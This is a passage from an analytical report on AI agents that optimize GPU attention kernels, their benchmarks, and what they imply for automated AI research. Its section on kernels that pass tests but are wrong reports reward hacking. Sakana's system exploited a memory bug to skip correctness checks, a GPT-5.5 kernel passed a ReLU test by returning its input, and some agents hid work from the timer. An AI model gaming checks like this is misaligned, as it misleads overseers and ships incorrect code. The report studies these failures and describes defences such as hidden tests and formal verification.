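People also kept improving on FA4. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), a draft dated September, describes a kernel from Meta and Colfax Research. Jay Shah also co-wrote FA4. The kernel is written in TLX, an extension of Triton. The paper does not mention any AI agent, so the kernel appears to be the work of human experts.

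In version 20, AVO's agent removed the branch that decides when to rescale but kept the multiplication. Stashuk and colleagues' main idea is to remove the multiplication too. They rely on the same cancellation that lets FA4 skip small corrections, but they set the reference point m once instead of updating it occasionally. The correction factor is then always 1, so the kernel needs no correction warps.

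The maximum kept the numbers in range, but with a fixed m, very large scores can overflow and very small ones can underflow to zero. For non-causal attention, the kernel relies on the scores staying within limits, outside which its exponential routine can return invalid numbers. For most causal inputs, it takes m from the first block of keys, checks the result, and recomputes any tile that fails. No tile failed in the tests at a head dimension of 128, but those tests used only random inputs from a normal distribution.

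The kernel also replaces the hardware's exponentials with a cheaper approximation in the non-causal case. Stashuk and colleagues used FA4's timing script on a B200 at six lengths from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens:

| Computation | Average gain over FA4 |
|---|---|
| Forward, non-causal | 13.0% |
| Forward, causal | −1.5% |
| Backward, non-causal | 10.4% |
| Backward, causal | 8.0% |

This is nearly the opposite of AVO's result, since AVO's lead over FA4 in NVIDIA's main benchmark was mostly on causal attention. The fixed-shift kernel peaked at 1,787 TFLOPS, 7% above AVO's 1,668, although on a different machine. AVO's kernel is probably faster on causal attention.

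The speed on non-causal attention comes with a loss of accuracy. The output error, measured against a more precise computation, was about twice FA4's, and the query-gradient error was about six times FA4's. Both kernels stayed within the tests' tolerance. AVO's correctness test may have been too strict for its agent to make the same trade-off.

In a separate profile, the tensor cores were busy for 96% of cycles on one long non-causal input. Removing every remaining pause would have made that kernel only 3.7% faster at the same clock speed. Neither people nor agents can speed up non-causal attention much more on this chip through better scheduling alone.

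### An agent in AVO's style and an agent that people question

Outsiders don't have access to AVO, so they have to build something similar to test its approach. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Snowflake and Carnegie Mellon, describes one such agent, ARSENAL. It used Claude Opus 4.8 and had a profiler, manuals, reference code, and a store of lessons from earlier attempts. Its task was to match FlashAttention-3 on an H200 in 26 configurations without using NVIDIA's kernel libraries. After 62 hours and $660 in model fees, its best kernel ran at half of FlashAttention-3's speed, and the agent had made no real progress after step 35 of 133.

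ARSENAL's failure is weak evidence about whether AVO works, because the two systems differ in the ways that AVO's designers think matter. In ARSENAL, a fixed program chose each optimization from a list of sixteen, and the model only carried it out, in a fresh session every time. AVO's agent chooses its own next step and keeps the history of its search. ARSENAL's task was also broader than AVO's, which covered eight regular shapes. ARSENAL does show how memory can do harm. Its agent recorded that one configuration had hit a hardware limit, which FlashAttention-3 does not hit, and later sessions accepted the note without the reasoning behind it.

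Oliaro and colleagues then tested KernelSeek, in which a similar model had fewer prepared tools and a person asked it questions. KernelSeek reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed on the same 26 configurations, in the same week. When the person asked which configurations were lowering the average, the agent found that several head dimensions were running on a slow backup kernel at a hundredth of the target speed. Fixing this raised the average from 0.44 to 0.96 in four hours. The researchers acknowledge that each system ran only once and that KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related kernel, which weakens the comparison.

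They went on to produce a full attention kernel for Blackwell. Its speed depends heavily on the opponent:

| Inputs | Compared with FA4 | Compared with the fastest of FA4, FlashInfer and cuDNN |
|---|---|---|
| FA4's own test grid | 1.44× | 1.09× |
| Unusual cases | 2.02× | 1.42× |
| Sweeps like those in the attention papers | 1.30× | 0.92× |
| Production shapes | 1.10× | 1.02× |
| All 124 inputs | 1.46× | 1.07× |

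KernelSeek's 46% lead over FA4 isn't directly comparable with AVO's average of 3%, because KernelSeek's inputs include decode, irregular batches and 8-bit formats, some of which FA4 handles slowly. Its times also include launching the kernel, which makes up much of the total on short inputs. On ordinary prefill, AVO's specialty, cuDNN 9.19 beat KernelSeek's kernel, so AVO's is probably faster there. KernelSeek's kernel covers far more cases, and anyone can download it.

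*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another system from November, is relevant to how much AVO owed to FA4's source code. One agent plans the design and another writes the code. They can run, time and disassemble a reference kernel, but by default they cannot read its source. Across 29 configurations of 27 operations, including attention, ForgeKernel averaged 1.10 times the speed of the reference kernels and matched or beat them in 25 configurations. These figures use the best run for each configuration, and disassembly reveals a good deal about how a kernel works. Even so, agents can reach expert speed without copying expert source. ForgeKernel's advantage over kernels from a general-purpose coding agent was at most 9.5%, so a strong model in an ordinary harness could already come close to its speed.

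### Strength of the opponent and degree of steering

The cases differ widely in both respects:

| Kernel or system | Opponent | Result | Human part in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelEvolve | PyTorch baselines | 1.25× to 17× | Not comparable, since it runs as a production service |
| AlphaEvolve, attention | Google's compiled kernel | 1.32× | None |
| Best assisted mixture-of-experts entry | FlashInfer | 1.68× | Direction |
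| KernelSeek, Blackwell | Fastest of three libraries | 1.07× | Questions and directions |
| Fixed-shift attention | FA4 | 1.07× | Apparently all of it |
| CAKE, forward attention | FA4 | 1.0045× | Approval of compiler changes |
| AVO, multi-head attention | cuDNN | Up to 1.035× | None |

The strength of the baseline explains the size of the gains better than the amount of human steering does. Against the best attention kernels, every average or single-shape gain in the table is below 10%, whether people steered the agent, left it alone or wrote the kernel themselves. AVO's 3.5% gain is among the smallest and among the hardest to obtain. AVO is distinguished by the combination of a very strong baseline and a week without human intervention.

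Whether human steering helps is less clear. Shui and colleagues' entries and KernelSeek both suggest that it does, but in each comparison the harness changed along with the human role. SyFI's first place and AVO's own result show that an agent can also do well without it. AVO may do well because it automates the most useful part of steering. KernelSeek's developers supplied no code and mostly pushed the agent to try a new approach when it stalled. AVO's supervisor also redirects the agent when it stalls, and the ablations suggest that AVO depends heavily on this supervisor.

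Oliaro and colleagues have designed, but not run, an experiment to test this explanation. Four systems would start from the same Blackwell kernel with the same model and budget. The first would be a tool-rich loop like ARSENAL, and the second a plain coding agent. The third and fourth would be questioned whenever they stalled, the third by an automatic questioner and the fourth by a person. If the third did as well as the fourth, kernel agents would need their conclusions questioned, but not necessarily by a human.

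## Fast kernels that pass the tests and are still wrong

Every speedup reported so far assumes that the faster kernel computes the right answer. The agents' developers check this by running each kernel on a limited set of inputs and comparing its output with a reference. Let C be the set of correct kernels and T the set of kernels that pass the test. A fair test passes every correct kernel, so T contains C, along with some kernels whose faults the test misses. An agent rewarded for speed looks for the fastest kernel in T, and

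highest speed in T ≥ highest speed in C

Leaving out work usually saves time, so a kernel that omits a memory fence, ignores a rare case or skips the computation altogether may be faster than any correct one. Nobody has to intend this, because even random edits would eventually lead to such kernels if the search kept the fastest ones that passed the tests. A longer search has more chances to find one. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "reward hacking" for cases where training leads a model to unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Kernel researchers also apply the term to agents that exploit a benchmark.

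A loose test can pass a wrong kernel even without a search. For 16-bit numbers, KernelBench accepts errors of up to about 0.01. If all the correct outputs are smaller than that, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two kernels that passed this way, although the setup did not reward the model for speed.

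### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The best-known case involves Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that announced an automatic kernel writer on 20 February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes a system in which several language models translate PyTorch operations into CUDA and then speed them up by evolutionary search. On 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, the kernels at least matched PyTorch's speed, with a median speedup of 1.52×. For a few operations, including some 3D convolutions, the reported speedup was 50× or more.

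Sakana published the kernels, and a Twitter user, @main_horse, ran them and helped establish that the system had cheated through a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which sometimes let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Lange and colleagues do not explain the exploit further, but *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a weakness in KernelBench that would permit something similar. The benchmark runs the reference before the new kernel. If the reference's answer is still in memory, the new kernel can return it without computing anything.

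Sakana admitted the problem within four days, in a statement quoted by the trade site Hackster in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company also tightened its evaluation code and added a description of the exploit to its report. *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia article, quotes Ha's revised estimate of the gain as "closer to the 10% to 100% level".

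In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published a fuller correction in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13×, which fell to 1.49× after they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50× to 120×.

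Sakana's researchers wrote that they had tested their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for exploitative code. But it was other people who found the exploit, because they could run the kernels themselves.

### Two audits from 2026

Newer models still exploit narrow tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) tested seven models on KernelBench, whose standard inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. One task is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged whenever it had the shape used in the test. Since the test contained no negative numbers, the kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374×.

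Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. They also let PyTorch use the tensor cores for 32-bit matrix multiplication, which made the baseline more realistic. Together, these changes cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43× to 0.88×. The new baseline caused most of that drop, and the hidden tests affected 11.6% of problems. On the simplest tasks, the hidden tests alone lowered the average from 1.37× to 1.17×.

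Other faults depend on input size or thread timing, so changing the input values is not enough to expose them. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) looks for these faults with formal verification, which tries to prove a property for every permitted input. A language model annotates the code with statements about which memory each thread may use, and a separate program checks whether the proof holds. The proof covers memory errors and race conditions, but not whether the kernel computes the right function.

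The team, from NVIDIA and Stanford, examined 740 implementations, most of them AI-generated. They proved 11.4% safe and reported potential bugs in 78.6%. More than half of these bugs were integer overflows, many of which need enormous inputs, so the second figure is less serious than it sounds. For example, one kernel multiplies two dimensions as signed 32-bit integers, which fails when they are 65,536 and 32,768 because the product is one more than the largest number that fits.

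Chatterjee and colleagues also put the verifier inside an optimization loop. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote kernels for 11 tasks, with seven runs per task. In one version, the loop kept the fastest kernel that passed the ordinary tests, and only 12 of the 77 runs ended with a kernel that the verifier could prove safe. In the other, the loop accepted a new best kernel only after a successful proof. All 77 runs then ended with a verified kernel, and these kernels ran at 99% of the speed of those from the first version.

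None of the faults in the unverified kernels appeared on the benchmark's input shapes, so more tests on those shapes would not have exposed them. The audit also covered a separate collection of highly optimized kernels, in which the verifier proved all nine attention and transformer implementations safe.

### The same request in different batches

A kernel can also give answers that are individually acceptable but inconsistent. A server that runs a language model groups requests from different users into batches, and the grouping changes from moment to moment. A kernel is batch invariant if one request's output does not depend on which other requests share its batch. For a kernel K, a request x and any two batches B and B′ that contain x, this means

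K(B) at x = K(B′) at x, bit for bit

The property can fail because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Kernels often choose the order based on batch size. When a batch is small, a decode kernel may split each request's keys among many groups of threads to keep the GPU busy, then add up the partial results. In one agent-written kernel, the formula for the number of pieces gives 64 for a long request on its own but 5 when the request shares a batch with 15 similar ones.

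The differences are tiny and usually within the test's tolerance. But a language model feeds each token it produces into the next step, so they can eventually change the text. That makes errors harder to reproduce. It can also cause problems in reinforcement learning, where the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them should compute the same probabilities for the model.

Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 131 released kernels written by agents. Batch invariance was a meaningful requirement for 83 of them, and 19 of those (23%) violated it. Attention kernels did worst, with confirmed violations in at least half of those to which the requirement applied. They did not measure a matching set of human-written kernels, but engineers also adapt their code to the batch size for speed, so the fault is not unique to agents.

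BIEvolve, introduced in October, is an addition to existing kernel agents that rejects kernels whose output for a request can change with the batch size. It first checks the source code for forbidden dependencies, such as a number of splits that varies with the batch size. After the ordinary correctness test, it runs the same request alone and in larger batches and compares the outputs bit for bit. Only kernels that pass both checks are timed, and the agent receives an explanation of each rejection.

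Bao and colleagues tried BIEvolve with three agents, all running Gemini 3.7 Flash on an H100. The middle columns give the share of kernels with no confirmed violation among those that passed the ordinary correctness test:

| Agent | Without BIEvolve | With BIEvolve | Speedup retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Search | 75.7% | 97.4% | 86.4% |
| Iterative Agent | 48.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| Evolve Agent | 78.4% | 89.2% | 102.0% |
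| All three | 67.6% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

Without BIEvolve, about a third of the kernels that passed the ordinary test were not batch invariant. Fixing most of them reduced the speedup by about 8% on average. The reduction for any one agent is uncertain because the kernels with and without BIEvolve came from separate searches, and the Evolve Agent's kernels were slightly faster with BIEvolve. In a separate test on 200 labeled kernels, BIEvolve caught 92% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejected 2% of the others.

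### What AVO's correctness test covers

Chen and colleagues say little about AVO's correctness test except that it compares kernels with a reference and gives those that fail a score of zero. They ran the same test on the finished attention kernels in the sweep over 80 input shapes, many more than the agent had tuned for.

Another NVIDIA project from the same month described its test in much more detail. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark of 235 kernel problems, and 13 names appear on both their paper and AVO's. They flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions for reward hacking. Some of these kernels saved the answer from the correctness check and returned it during timing, while others moved work to a place where the timer did not count it. The table compares the two published descriptions:

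| Part of the test | SOL-ExecBench | AVO |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | Yes, in several trials | Yes, number of trials not given |
| Tolerance | Set for each workload from repeated reference runs | Not given |
| Inputs | Random, and different in each trial | Not given |
| Defenses against cheating the timer | Fresh inputs, cleared cache, checks for hidden work | None described |
| Race conditions and determinism | No dedicated test described | No test described |
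| Inspection of the code | A language model, plus people for new baselines | None described |

The AVO team may have run some of these checks without reporting them, especially given the overlap in authors. The crudest forms of cheating would also be easy to notice in AVO's results. A kernel that returned a saved answer would appear many times faster than cuDNN and would probably exceed the limit of the tensor cores. AVO's kernel is 3.5% faster than cuDNN and stays well below that limit.

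Small faults are harder to rule out, because they can produce gains as small as AVO's lead. In a rough calculation with no causal mask and with queries, keys and values drawn from a standard normal distribution, a typical attention output at 32,768 tokens is only about 0.009. It is this small because averaging over so many tokens cancels most of the variation. A kernel that skipped one of the 256 blocks of keys would save about 0.4% of the work and typically change the output by 0.0006. Nearly all of those errors would fall within KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01. Nothing suggests that AVO's kernel skips a block, but readers need to know the tolerance used to test it to tell whether the test would have caught such an error.

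If the agent's kernel has a rescaling threshold like FA4's, ordinary random inputs will almost never trigger rescaling after the first block, so tests that use them could also miss a bug in the rescaling code. Multiplying the queries and keys by 3, as in Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests, makes the scores nine times as large. Measured in powers of two, the running maximum then typically rises by about 20 over a long sequence, well past FA4's threshold of 8.

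Race conditions are a particular concern because the agent replaced a memory fence with a lighter one in version 20. Chen and colleagues give a sound reason why this should be safe but report no test of it. A race might corrupt only one launch in 10,000. A test with 100 launches would then miss it 99% of the time, while about 30,000 launches would give a 95% chance of catching it. Those launches would take less than three minutes at 5.3 milliseconds each. Comparing their outputs bit for bit would also test whether the kernel is deterministic.

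Batch invariance is probably less of a problem for AVO's prefill kernel than for its decode kernels. If the prefill kernel processes each query tile's keys in a fixed order, as FA4 does, other requests in the batch should not affect the result. The decode kernels that AVO wrote for the H100 are more likely to split the keys according to the batch size. Chen and colleagues do not report testing the prefill or decode kernels for batch invariance.

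The test needs to be stricter when the agent produces many wrong kernels. During stalls in AVO's 24-hour experiments, the agent alternated between "faster-but-incorrect and correct-but-slower candidates". The test caught the incorrect ones, but the agent kept producing more that gained speed by being wrong. If a long search produces 100 of these and the test misses 1% of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The fault would then be hard to remove, because the commit rule would not let a slower, repaired kernel replace the faulty one.

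Nobody has shown a fault in AVO's attention kernels, but NVIDIA has not released the code, so outsiders have not been able to check it for faults as @main_horse did with Sakana's. NVIDIA could run Chatterjee and colleagues' verifier on the kernels, provided it supports the Blackwell instructions the kernels use. If NVIDIA published the kernels and the test script, outsiders could check both.

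## What a faster kernel is worth to AI research

A laboratory that installed the agent's attention kernel would gain less than the benchmarks suggest, even if the kernel were correct on every input, because attention is only one of the operations that a model runs. Let p be attention's share of the running time and s the factor by which attention speeds up. If the old running time counts as 1, the new one is

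T = (1 − p) + p/s

By Amdahl's law, the total time a faster attention kernel saves depends on how much of that time attention takes. If attention takes 20%, the 10.5% lead over FA4 cuts total time to 0.8 + 0.2/1.105 ≈ 0.981 of the original, a saving of 1.9%. The 3.5% lead over cuDNN saves 0.7%. An infinitely fast attention kernel would save only 20%.

### Attention's share of the running time

Chen and colleagues timed the kernel on its own and give no figure for a whole model, but the size of a published model allows an estimate. Qwen3-8B, whose head layout they used in one of their grouped-query tests, has 36 layers and about 6.95 billion parameters apart from its vocabulary tables. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 13.9 billion. Causal attention over N tokens adds 4 × 128 × N/2 operations per token for each of the 32 heads in each layer, because a token attends to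 half of the text on average. That comes to about 295,000 × N:

| Prompt length | Attention's share of the arithmetic | Saving if attention is 10.5% faster | Saving if attention is 3.5% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 16,384 | 26% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 32,768 | 41% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 131,072 | 74% | 7.0% | 2.5% |

A share of 20% corresponds to a prompt of about 12,000 tokens. Attention's share of the running time is probably somewhat higher than its share of the arithmetic, since it tends to use the tensor cores less fully than plain matrix multiplication does. But both speedups in the table are best cases. If the speedup is instead 2.45%, the agent's average lead over FA4 on grouped-query attention, the saving at 32,768 tokens is about 1%. All of these savings are limited to prefill, since the kernel does not speed up decode.

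In training, the gain is smaller still. The forward pass of attention has two matrix multiplications and the backward pass has five, one of which recomputes the scores. If both passes run equally efficiently, the forward pass takes two sevenths of attention's time, and the savings of 1.9% and 0.7% shrink to 0.54% and 0.2%. Some training programs run the forward pass twice to avoid storing its intermediate results, which would raise the 0.54% to about 0.8%. Google measured a gain of the same order with AlphaEvolve, where a 23% faster matrix kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

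On a large fleet, such savings can be worth millions of dollars a year. According to The Next Web (2026), a post by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, most likely refers to a cluster of about 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. A saving of 0.54% would free the equivalent of 540 of them, worth about $14 million a year at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. NVIDIA has not published the cost of the seven-day run, but Oliaro and colleagues' agent used only $660 in model fees over 62 hours, so the savings would probably be many times the cost of the run.

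The effect on the pace of research is much smaller. A training run of 100 days would finish 13 hours earlier.

### Bing Xu's larger claim

Bing Xu, joint first author on the AVO paper, has called AVO perhaps the first superhuman intelligence in software and has described human cognition as the bottleneck. These claims go far beyond cheaper training runs. Xu knows the field well, and NVIDIA's author page credits him with creating or co-creating several deep-learning systems, including MXNet and AITemplate, but he is also describing his own work.

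Chen and colleagues write that AVO points to "a broader path for autonomous optimization", which could extend to other software where speed matters and to scientific fields that need long exploration.

"Superhuman" is fair if it means that the agent's kernel beat the best available expert kernels in the tested settings. Chess programs have been superhuman in that sense for decades. "Intelligence in software" suggests a broader ability, but AVO's results are uneven even within kernel writing. It lost to expert code on about nine in ten workloads of one H100 task.

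Amdahl's law makes the remark about human cognition more precise. Suppose people do 10% of a project and agents do the other 90% ten times as fast as people did. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of its original time, and the human part accounts for more than half of that. Faster agents would then help little unless they also took over some of the human work. This calculation counts only labor, but AI research also requires running experiments, so computing power may be the bottleneck instead.

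### The argument for a feedback loop

If people are the bottleneck and agents can replace them, AI could start to speed up its own development. For kernels, the argument has four premises:

1. Agents can write faster kernels than experts can.
2. Faster kernels let a laboratory train larger models and run more experiments on the same chips.
3. More training and more experiments lead to better models.
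4. Better models write still faster kernels and do other research better.

If all four hold, each round of improvement brings the next one sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses the general form of this idea, "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. The company says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

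Even if all the premises are true, progress may not run away. Suppose the first round makes training 10% faster and each later round brings half the gain of the one before. The total speedup then levels off at about 21%. If every round instead makes training another 10% faster, the speed doubles about every seven rounds. If the gains grow, progress accelerates. The dispute is therefore mainly about the size of the effects.

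### Kernel tests in system cards

The best evidence that newer models write faster code comes from system cards, in which developers report a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic has used kernel writing as one test of whether a model could automate AI research. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a set of online notes on system cards, Opus 4.6 reached a 190× speedup on the hard kernel task, and the later Mythos Preview reached 399×.

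Opus 4.6 is also the model behind AVO, whose best lead over cuDNN was 3.5%. That small lead is compatible with the 190× speedup because a speedup that large is possible only when the starting code is very slow. For the same reason, the jump to 399× doesn't mean that Mythos Preview would double AVO's lead.

Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to the feedback argument, because the task is to speed up training itself. Each new model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3×. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52×. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. For Mythos 5, released in June, Data Science Dojo reports a speedup of 69.61× on what appears to be the same test.

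This strongly supports the claim that better models are better at optimization. It is weaker evidence about the speed of a frontier training run, because engineers have already tuned that code heavily, while the test starts with code that nobody has tuned. The speedup also grew 17-fold in the 11 months from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, but only by about a third in the next two months, from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. There may be little left to speed up in such a small program.

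Anthropic has since stopped relying on such tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of the company's automated research tasks. Anthropic did not run these tasks on the new model, and now judges the risk of automated research mainly from how the model performs in its staff's daily work and from the overall pace of progress.

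### Hardware limits and one-time gains

Kernel speed also has a limit, which research in general may not have. AVO's attention kernel runs at 74% of the tensor cores' peak speed, so no later kernel that does the same arithmetic in the same number format can be more than 35% faster on a B200. With attention at 20% of the running time, reaching the peak would cut prefill time by about 5%. The agent's progress slowed well short of that peak.

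A wider version of this objection is that the chips themselves will not improve meaningfully. Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University argued this in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), saying that physical limits on moving data to and from memory constrain progress. Dan Fu, who heads kernel work at Together AI, replied that current software still leaves much of each chip's performance unused. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he expects that designing software and hardware together will unlock "the next order of magnitude in performance".

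Faster kernels alone could not deliver a tenfold gain. A training program that uses 40% of a chip's peak speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast on that chip. The rest would have to come from lower-precision number formats, different model designs or new hardware. Fu's argument therefore supports work across the whole system more than another week of tuning one kernel.

A faster kernel is also a one-time gain. Once a laboratory has installed it, training stays 0.5% faster, and an agent trained on slightly more data because of that speedup would hardly be better at writing kernels.

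The usual reply is that new chips and model designs keep creating room for improvement. Blackwell did this for attention because NVIDIA sped up the tensor cores but not the exponential units. The agent's 4.1× speedup on GatedDeltaNet suggests that new operations have even more room. If such an operation took half of a model's running time, the same speedup would reduce the total to 0.5 + 0.5/4.1 ≈ 0.62 of the original, a 38% reduction. That is about 20 times the reduction from the best attention result if attention took 20% of the running time.

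A single service can also need kernels for many combinations of model and hardware. maderix gives the example of a hypothetical service with five model designs, four kinds of chip, three number formats and four ranges of batch size, which makes 240 cases before accounting for sequence length. maderix uses the example to argue for compilers, since somebody has to test and maintain all those kernels, but it also shows how much kernel work there is for agents to do.

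However, each new chip mostly resets these gains rather than adding to them. If a laboratory uses a chip for three years, and its kernels run at 80% of their eventual speed for the first six months, the laboratory loses 20% of six months, or 1.2 months out of 36. An agent that tuned everything in the first week would recover about 3% of the chip's lifetime output. The laboratory could make a similar gain on the next chip, but only as often as hardware makers release new ones. If Dettmers is right that GPUs will stop improving, these opportunities will stop too.

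AI might shorten that schedule. OpenAI used its own models in developing its Jalapeno chip and took nine months to get from design to the version sent for manufacture, according to maderix. But agents are less reliable on unfamiliar hardware. maderix cites a March benchmark, KernelCraft, on which GPT-5.2 solved 56% of the basic operations for new kinds of chips and almost none of the larger blocks. The agents' code was 2.5 times as fast as the compiler's, while human experts' code was 20 times as fast. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the gap may have narrowed.

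### Research without an automatic score

Kernel writing suits agents because a computer can grade every attempt within minutes. The tests sometimes pass incorrect kernels, but most research has no test nearly as good. Nobody can find out in minutes whether a new training method will still work in a model a thousand times larger, or whether a question is worth a year's study.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this divide when it tested Mythos 5.1 before release. Its findings, which Anthropic published in the system card, describe the model as especially strong where success metrics are clear and feedback is abundant. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but it remained below expert level on open-ended research reports and on judging conceptual arguments. METR suspects that the model's strengths alone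 are not enough to fully automate AI research or drastically accelerate it.

Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgment is improving. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had chosen an unproductive next step, and asked models what they would do instead. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged the answers. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had gone badly, the 64% does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, although it relies on a Claude model's judging.

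In an April 2026 experiment, Claude agents themselves researched whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by the share of the performance gap between the two models that it recovered. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. However, people had first chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, which turned the research question into something like a kernel benchmark. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

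How much this matters depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up most of the work even without good judgment, because each researcher could direct many more experiments. Someone would still have to decide which experiments should get the chips, and that decision becomes more important as ideas become easier to try.

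### What kernel engineers gain

Saving engineers' time may be worth more than saving on chips. maderix estimates that only a few hundred people in the world can write kernels of FlashAttention's quality, far fewer than are needed. A researcher with a new kind of attention usually can't get one of them to spend months on it. Without a fast kernel, the new design may look worse than ordinary attention simply because its code is slow. An agent that produces a decent kernel overnight lets the researcher test the idea itself, even if the kernel doesn't beat cuDNN.

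Fu said in January, two months before AVO appeared, that agents were already good enough to be useful for writing GPU kernels, which he called the "final boss" of programming work. He compared using them to managing interns, who need clear context, well-divided tasks and someone who knows the field to check the results. Dettmers, who disagrees with him about hardware, agreed with him about agents and told listeners to use them or be left behind. Hazy Research's engineers also report large gains from agents but still do the design themselves.

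These accounts include more caveats than Xu's. An engineer who manages agents like interns still limits how fast the work goes, but the engineer's judgment keeps it on course. AVO needed no such direction during its week on attention, though people had set up the task.

Engineers' impressions can also overstate the gain. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the estimate very unlikely to be right if it means that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast on everything, including meetings and thinking. Amdahl's law shows how a sincere estimate can mislead. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes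 ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

METR has tried to measure the whole effect instead of relying on such estimates. Between August and October, its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

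The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers, and outsiders cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

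Anthropic and METR disagree about how close this is to being dangerous. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, puts METR's central estimate at about 1.9× and objects to Anthropic's November conclusion that its newest model had not crossed the threshold either.

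The numbers are consistent with both views. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives an acceleration of about 1.7×, just under a doubling. The same calculation at the top of METR's range gives 2.5×.

Kernels like AVO's can account for only a small part of a 1.7× acceleration in AI progress. Even if faster training translated fully into faster progress, reaching 1.7× would take about 100 successive gains of 0.54%, the saving estimated above for the agent's best attention result.
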